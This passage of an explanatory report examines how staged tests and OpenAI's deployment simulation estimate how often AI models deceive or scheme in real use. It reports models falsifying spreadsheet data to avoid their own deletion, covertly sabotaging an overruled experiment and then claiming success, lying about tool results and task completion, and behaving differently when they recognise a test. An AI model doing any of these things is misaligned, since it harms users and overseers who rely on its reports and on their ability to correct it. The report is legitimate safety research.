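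A situation with a low deception rate can account for most of the deception in deployment if it occurs often enough. In Apollo's Impossible Coding Task, an agent receives an impossible software task, and the test checks whether it submits work and falsely claims that it succeeds. GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.1% of these runs, a tenth of its rate in the log falsification test with the strongly worded goal. But programmers probably give agents impossible tasks far more often than organisations ask them to report readings that could close the business. Suppose impossible tasks come up in one response in 10,000 and such readings in one in 10 million (both frequencies are invented). At a billion responses a day, these rates would produce 2,100 covert actions a day on impossible tasks and 21 in log falsification.

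The sum also includes every situation that the testers did not stage. If a model deceives in one of every million responses in those situations, they add about 1,000 cases a day, 25 times the 40 from situations like the staged ones.

### How far small changes move the rate

Even for a single situation, the deception rate depends on details that a forecaster could easily overlook, such as the definition of a covert action. Apollo's figure of 2.1% for the Impossible Coding Task uses a stricter definition that it adopted after GPT-5's release. Under the earlier definition, the figure was 57%. That revision alone lowers an average of 24 environments by 2.3 percentage points, which is almost as large as GPT-5's revised average. The choice of environments also matters. The average for o3 was 5.12% in the comparison with GPT-5 and 13% in the joint study a month later.

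In 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and LASR Labs, a London research programme, examined how an agent's set-up affects its behaviour. They built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals, and ran most configurations 100 times. With ordinary instructions, almost no model schemed, even when the incentives were strongest. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3 of 100 runs when it had to summarise a budget spreadsheet for a user. The agent noticed that its own deletion was the cheapest option listed, and falsified the data.

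The researchers then changed the instructions, tools and incentives in the budget setting. Some of the added instructions came from earlier tests designed to provoke scheming, and others from commercial products. Most of the commercial instructions had little effect, but one from Comet, an AI web browser, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%.

| Set-up for Gemini 3 Pro in the budget setting | Runs with scheming |
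|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 3% |
| Added instructions from provocative tests | 91% |
| Added instructions from Comet | 59% |
| Comet instructions, without the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Comet instructions, without any tools | 63% |
| Comet instructions, without the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Comet instructions, with the agent's analysis only one input among many | 7% |

With 100 runs, chance alone could explain the difference between 59% and 63%, but not the fall to 7%. A stable wish to survive would not obviously depend on whether the agent could edit files. Oversight did not deter scheming either. In some configurations, agents schemed more when the user promised to read the spreadsheet later. Their reasoning suggests that the promise drew their attention to the opportunity to edit it first.

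"An agent reads about its own replacement" is therefore too broad a category for the sum over situations. If 10,000 responses a day fell into it, the count would be 5,900 with the Comet instructions and 700 without the file-editing tool. A forecaster would need to know how often each combination of wording, tools and stakes occurs.

Google DeepMind found a similar sensitivity with Gram, a system in which one AI model simulates a workplace and another works in it as an agent. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the company's 2026 summary of this work, reports misbehaviour in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the simulating model tried to provoke it. In a budget scenario like the one above, removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. More generally, Lindner, Krakovna and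 Farquhar (2026) found that making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

The company also gave three Gemini models coding tasks in its real internal safety software, where the work gave them a chance to weaken the safeguards. No model schemed without special prompting. This result and the near-zero baseline in the four settings suggest that most staged rates overstate how often the same models scheme in everyday work. The Comet result is a reason for caution, because those instructions came from a product that people use.

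Selecting scenarios in which models scheme also raises published rates. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 AI-written scenarios for testing agents. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it during a trial run that included a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. They then varied one condition at a time and found that an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor. The selection rule works well for comparing conditions, but it excludes scenarios in which none of the four models schemed, so Ruan and colleagues do not offer their rates as estimates of how common scheming is in deployment.

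### When models recognise the test

The joint study found direct evidence that evaluation awareness can lower the rate of covert actions measured in a test. Covert actions by o3 increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its chain of thought, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

Anti-scheming training also raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. This increase cannot explain the whole fall in covert actions. Even if the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every run where it mentioned a test, its rate would have been at most 4.9%, well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.8%, against 8.7% before training. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the study could not count those cases.

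Apollo Research has withdrawn its claim that GPT-5's awareness of being tested was improving its behaviour. Apollo made the claim in the model's system card because GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in runs where it showed this awareness. When Apollo repeated the analysis with better graders, the correlation was still there across all 3,110 runs, though weak. It came from differences between environments, and within most of them there was no significant relationship.

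This can happen, for example, if environment A provokes many covert actions and does not look much like a test, while environment B provokes few and looks a lot like one.

| | Covert actions in aware runs | Covert actions in unaware runs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Environment B | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Both together | 60 of 600 (10%) | 460 of 1,400 (33%) |

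Awareness makes no difference within either environment, but aware runs look three times as honest when the data are combined. The Impossible Coding Task had resembled environment A, with a covert-action rate of 57% under the old definition and little sign of awareness.

GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs and about being tested for alignment in 14%, so Apollo could not rule out that it behaves worse outside these tests. The retraction removes one piece of evidence about GPT-5 but does not affect the experiment on o3, because the researchers in that experiment changed the model's reasoning themselves.

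Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. According to Google DeepMind's summary, Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test, but sometimes they treated it as a test of their skill at deception and tried to pass. The deception rate in a test could then be higher than the rate in real use.

Models' awareness of being tested may also become harder to detect. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compared the released o3 with a version from before its safety training. In the log falsification test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs in the earlier version to 0.7% in the released one, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts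 about the grader. They also found reasoning about grading or oversight in real traffic, in at most a few of every ten thousand conversations.

### What the testers claim

The testers mostly agree that their rates are not forecasts. Apollo describes the joint study's environments as stress tests in non-typical conditions, and OpenAI describes them as simulations of future scenarios. Staged tests can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and will engage in it under some conditions, and can help identify those conditions.

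In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures by inventing a scenario, running it, reading the transcripts and adjusting it. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research laboratory had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as this agent, secretly replaced a key input with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

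Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. But the team had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have elicited sabotage from other models. With only 20 runs each, a model that never sabotaged the experiment could also still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues call their frequencies rough. They say that what a transcript implies for deployment depends on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise there and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

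A sceptic could answer that extreme scenarios reveal little about a model's character, because the model may just be playing a part in the story. Google DeepMind's team accepts that role-play explains much of what Gram found. But one team member, replying to a reader, argued that a model which misbehaves whenever it meets certain trigger phrases is in effect misaligned, because nobody will manage to keep all such phrases out of real use. High volume strengthens this argument, because a phrase that appears in one response in 10 million would turn up 100 times a day at the reference volume.

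### Results on newer models

Apollo has continued to test OpenAI's models before release, and by 2026 most of its tests for covert action found none. OpenAI reports one exception for GPT-5.5, released in April, which lied about completing the Impossible Coding Task in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. That 22-point increase would raise an average across 24 environments by less than one percentage point. If such situations arise in one response in 10,000, as assumed earlier, it would add 22,000 false claims a day.

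Test awareness has risen over the same period. GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of runs, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, had the highest rate Apollo Research had seen up to May 2026, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of assessments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a much larger test. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems and checked whether it falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no cases. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. Apollo would have expected about 34 cases at the earlier rate, so the explanation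 almost certainly changed the model's behaviour.

Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% when set to reason for longer. Apollo had only three days for its tests. Given this awareness and the limited time, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. The rates would be even weaker evidence about a model that waited to misbehave until the stakes were high.

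## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasts checked against real use

Staged tests measure how a model behaves in chosen situations, but not how often those situations arise. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses real conversations, so each kind of situation appears as often as users bring it up. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with real use. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools in 198 of every 100,000 responses, and it did so in 207. Their forecast for another kind of deception was 21 times too low.

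### How the simulation works

Suppose that people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The researchers then take five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. They discard GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.
3. They run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
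4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, they fix a set of grading instructions. A grader model applies them to every new reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The result is a rate per response, so an analyst can multiply it by a number of responses without converting units. The analyst also doesn't have to estimate how common each situation is, because a random sample of messages contains the situations in their natural proportions.

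The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

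The sample covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. Several of these exclusions remove the longer, more consequential tasks in which a model has the most to misreport. The counts below therefore assume that all billion responses a day in the reference volume are of the kind OpenAI sampled.

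The check is also limited because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If it wrongly flags some harmless responses, it will do so before and after release, and the two rates can agree while both are too high. Agreement is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader's labels are correct.

### Challenging prompts and real use

OpenAI's safety reports have long included scores on challenging prompts, which it collects from real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. In the simulation study, Williams and colleagues compare these scores with rates from real use. GPT-5.1 produced forbidden sexual content involving minors on 8.7% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in only 9.4 of every 100,000 real responses. The first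 rate is about 900 times the second, and at the reference volume it would imply 87 million such responses a day instead of 94,000.

Dividing every test score by 900 would not solve the problem, because the ratio differs from one category to another. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Challenging prompts | Real use, per 100,000 responses | Ratio | Cases a day at the reference volume |
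|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 634,000 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 | 137,000 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 | 1,102,000 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 390,000 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 123,000 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 159,000 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 37,000 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | – | 46,000 |
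| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | – | 114,000 |

Graphic violence has the second-highest test score but is only the fifth most common category in real use. The ratio also changes between models within a single category. For sexual content involving minors, it was about 375 for GPT-5, 925 for GPT-5.1, 125 for GPT-5.2 and 280 for GPT-5.4.

A score of zero is especially easy to misread as a rate of zero in real use. All four models scored 0% on the challenging prompts for extremism, yet the grader flagged extremist content in real use of every one, from 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. At rates this low, every flag could be a false alarm. But the grader flagged so few GPT-5 responses that, unless it makes many more mistakes on GPT-5.4, most of its GPT-5.4 flags are correct.

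Difficult tests can also show a model getting worse when real use does not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, describes simulated conversations in which a difficult user raises self-harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the model ChatGPT had been using to 9.9% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments with the updated model, and said it would investigate the difference.

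### How well the forecasts did

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine categories of forbidden content have challenging-prompt scores, and three successive releases give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where their score stayed at 0% and so could not predict any change. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000, which is about 360,000 more responses a day at the reference volume.

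For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation's forecasts were right 8 times and those from the challenging prompts 9 times, about as often as coin tosses would be.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models). With that error, a forecast of 100,000 cases a day could mean 67,000 or 150,000 real ones. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. That is high, but correlation is a poor measure of the size of the errors, because it would be perfect even if every forecast were exactly ten times too low.

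A forecaster could also skip the simulation and assume that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A statistical test of whether the simulation was better gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

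Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most, beating the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair description of what the method is good for, but the comparison favours the simulation by construction, because the assumption of no change was bound to fail in categories picked for having changed a lot. Before a release, nobody knows which categories those will be.

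The overall result also depends on very few categories. The score measures how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were correct, and common kinds of misbehaviour dominate it. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking (described below) and gained most on lying about tools. Excluding just the fabricated-facts category would turn its small average loss into a gain.

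### What the researchers fixed in advance

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, which means they publicly filed their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the results. This protects against choosing a method after seeing which one performs best. Williams and colleagues give the full history, which is a little untidy.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes. One had made the forecasts from challenging prompts worse than they should have been. The other, a copying error, gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

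| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than assuming no change? | Better than challenging prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| With both mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The final version narrowly beats the challenging prompts, but the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and say this result should not count as confirmation. In fairness, nine categories are very few for such a test, and the corrections worked against the simulation.

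A raw score on the challenging prompts, such as 21% for harassment, is useless as a forecast, so the researchers converted the scores into predicted rates before comparing them with the simulation. For each category, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. This worked quite well for harassment, predicting 47.6 per 100,000 against a real rate of 63.4, while the simulation predicted 36.5. It failed for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4's score of 0% led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 against a real rate of 11.4, while the simulation predicted 12.0.

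### GPT-5.4's deception, category by category

Challenging-prompt scores exist only for forbidden content, so for deception the comparison is between the simulated rates and GPT-5.2's real rates. All rates in the table are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | GPT-5.4 cases a day at the reference volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 3.2 million |
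| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 2.6 million |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 2.5 million |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 2.1 million |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 352,000 |
| Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 345,000 |
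| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 83,000 |

The simulation's clearest success was forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. GPT-5.4 lied about them more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. Assuming no change between the models would have led to a forecast of 650,000 cases a day at the reference volume, but the real rate gives over 2 million.

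The forecast failed most clearly on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast corresponds to 17,000 cases a day, and the real rate to 352,000. Assuming no change would have given 110,000, which is also too low but much closer.

The category rates add up to 1,113 per 100,000 responses, but one response can fall into several categories. The share of responses that are deceptive in some way is therefore between 0.32%, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 1.1%, if they don't overlap at all. At the reference volume, that is between 3.2 million and 11.1 million deceptive responses a day. OpenAI's 2025 monitor of GPT-5 flagged 2.1% of responses, but it used a different definition and a different grader, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence that deception fell.

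Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The seven forecasts sum to 975 per 100,000, 12% below the real sum, although three of them were wrong by a factor of more than two. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates gives a sum of 909, or 18% below. The choice between simulating and assuming no change therefore makes little difference to a forecast of total deception, but a large difference to a forecast of lying about tools. If some kinds of deception do far more damage than others, the separate forecasts are the ones that matter.

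### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong through environment error, when the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or through prompt drift, when people send different messages after the release. (OpenAI's own terms are "resampling environment fidelity error" and "prompt distribution shift error".) To separate them, the researchers ran one more simulation after the release, with GPT-5.4 replying to messages from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

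forecast / real rate = (rate on old messages / rate on new messages) × (rate on new messages / real rate)

The first bracket measures prompt drift, because both of its rates come from simulations with the same model and software, and only the messages differ. The second measures environment error, because the messages for both rates come from the same period of real use, and only the conditions differ.

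Environment error was the larger problem, especially for the worst forecasts. Without it, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so it must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that differed from the software serving real users, and they have since fixed this.

OpenAI regards the finding as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the evidence that prompt drift is small comes from one release, of a model that resembled the one before it. A model with a major new tool could change what people ask far more, and the study has no evidence on that case.

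In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made during deployment, such as new standing instructions to the model. The weekly variation is a reason to sample from the latest weeks of traffic, which the study did not do. A single published rate, even an accurate one, is also an average over weeks that may have differed substantially.

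One way to reduce environment error is to compare two simulations instead of comparing a simulation with reality. If the artificial conditions distort both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. An analyst can then multiply the old model's real rate by the simulated change:

corrected forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000 and its simulated rate was 37.6, about a third too low. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Multiplying that by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to its simulated rate (56.0 / 37.6) gives a corrected forecast of 54.4, compared with a real rate of 63.4. Applying the same correction to all nine categories of forbidden content in the challenging-prompt comparison lowers the median error for GPT-5.4 from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold, though it makes some individual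 forecasts worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a similar approach for its next models. OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the results. It forecast about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with two statistically significant changes. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and harmful replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. At the reference volume, that means about 200,000 more responses a day with forbidden sexual content and 100,000 fewer harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI used a lenient threshold that can let through one false signal for every ten categories tested, so one of the two changes could be due to chance. It also forecast harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses, or 86,000 a day.

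The simulation had improved by then. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated and real rates on traffic from the same period, the median error was 1.2-fold. However, the pipeline had changed so much since GPT-5.5's release that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only model for which OpenAI had committed to forecasts before seeing the outcome and then tested them.

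### Whether models recognise the simulation

Models should suspect a test less often in replayed conversations than in invented ones, because real people wrote the messages. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. A monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment. A second monitor looked for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

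| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The scheming tests come from the joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Reward-hacking tests check whether a model games the scoring of its task. SWE-Bench is a public test of software engineering. Many of the real conversations that the model misidentified as tests came from people trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with school assignments.

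The first row matters most for forecasting. A model that misbehaves only when a conversation looks real to it would have almost no occasion to misbehave in the scheming tests, but it would in about 95% of both simulated and real conversations. A simulation could therefore catch such a model where a scheming test would not. This assumes that the model has no subtler way of telling a replayed conversation from a live one, which equal rates on this question do not prove.

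The first two rows of the scheming column show how much the chain of thought can leave out. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning did not mention an alignment test in any run, although the separate copy recognised essentially every transcript as a test. Nearly all of the 26.8% came from a single test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore poor evidence that a test looks real, but this does not show that the model was silently aware, because recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing it unprompted.

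### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and the files and services will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also be dangerous, because it could do the damage that the researchers want to forecast.

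OpenAI's answer is a tool simulator, a second AI model that writes the response each tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. They supplied the simulator with four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any failure of the tool.
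- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses.
- Access to network services that allows it to read but not to change anything.

The researchers measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a more capable judge might still find differences.

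Realism may be harder to maintain with newer models. OpenAI used the same technique to test GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received serious misbehaviour flags on 0.063% of tasks, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from a mixture of models, part of the gap between it and Astra's simulated tasks may reflect Astra's tendencies rather than a flaw in the simulation. Astra's flag rate remained lower than Sol's by about the same margin after excluding tasks in which either model showed suspicion, which suggests that stated suspicion did not produce the difference.

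### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's traffic because the conversations are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators let people use the ChatGPT models of the time for free if they agreed to have their chats published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real use.

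Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data but still useful. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave more about 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat simulation at about the rate seen in real use, although no model was doing this when people wrote the messages.

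Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for the behaviours that matter most here. Sheahan and Carroll class six categories as closely connected with agents' work: false claims of completion, false claims of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. These are six of the seven kinds of deception in the table for GPT-5.4. Errors on them were about 37 times as large as on the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that Sheahan and Carroll give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. Larger errors on these categories do make sense, because short conversations give a model few chances to misreport its work. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample consists of conversations with no more than two user messages, and 3% consists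 of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. That larger increase is expected, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the chain of thought expressed doubt.

A public collection of chats allows comparisons between companies, which private data does not. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat messages with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and their ranking on WildChat was almost identical to their ranking on Petri. That could mean a model's behavior in ordinary chats indicates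 how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They have no evidence to decide between the two.

### New and rare misbehaviour

The automated search for unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded once, in a retrospective test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed it only after release. When the researchers later simulated that release, the search found it. This was an easy case in one respect, because calculator hacking was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

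For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new behaviours. They then calculated how common a new behaviour could be and still go undetected. They assumed that the search would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new behaviours. They limited the chance of missing any of them to 5%, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

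If a behaviour occurs on average 20 times in 700,000 responses, a sample of that size has almost exactly a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten cases. The detection limit is therefore 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%, and rarer behaviours could go unseen. At the reference volume, a behaviour just below this limit would still occur about 28,600 times a day.

The true limit may be higher, because the search might miss a behaviour that occurs ten or more times. The limit is also higher before a release, when the researchers have fewer conversations to replay. For the 200,000 conversations in the GPT-5.2 sample, the same rule gives a limit of 0.01%, or 100,000 cases a day.

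Known behaviours are easier to track, because the grader has instructions for them and a few cases are enough for a rough estimate. According to OpenAI, the lowest rate these experiments can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The reference volume of one billion messages a day would contain 5,000 cases.

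Larger samples lower these limits only in proportion to their size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet it would happen 100 times a day at the reference volume. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. As an invented example, suppose all such failures occur in one type of conversation, which makes up one in 1,000. A random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 conversations of this type and probably no failures. A million conversations of this type would contain about 100 failures, or one in 10,000. Multiplying that rate by one in 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. This method works only if the researchers know which types of conversation are risky. It would miss any failure that arises in another type, or from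 a tool that did not exist when people wrote the messages.

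## Anthropic's forecasts of failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 prompts and finds no deception can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. At the reference volume, 0.3% would mean 3 million deceptive responses a day. In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the closest ones to the much larger number of prompts in deployment. When they extrapolated to a hundred times as many prompts, 86% of their forecasts of dangerous answers were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, they checked the forecasts against more test prompts, not real use.

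### What zero failures prove

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

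*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and advised using it when a report covers more than 30 patients.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day at that bound, at the reference volume |
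|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The bound is valid only if the tests are independent. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 situations in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the effective *n* is 100 and the bound rises to 3%.

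### Elicitation probability

The rule of three treats a prompt on which the model would never lie the same as one on which it lies once in 500 attempts but didn't lie during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour being tested. This probability is often small but not zero, because models choose their words partly at random.

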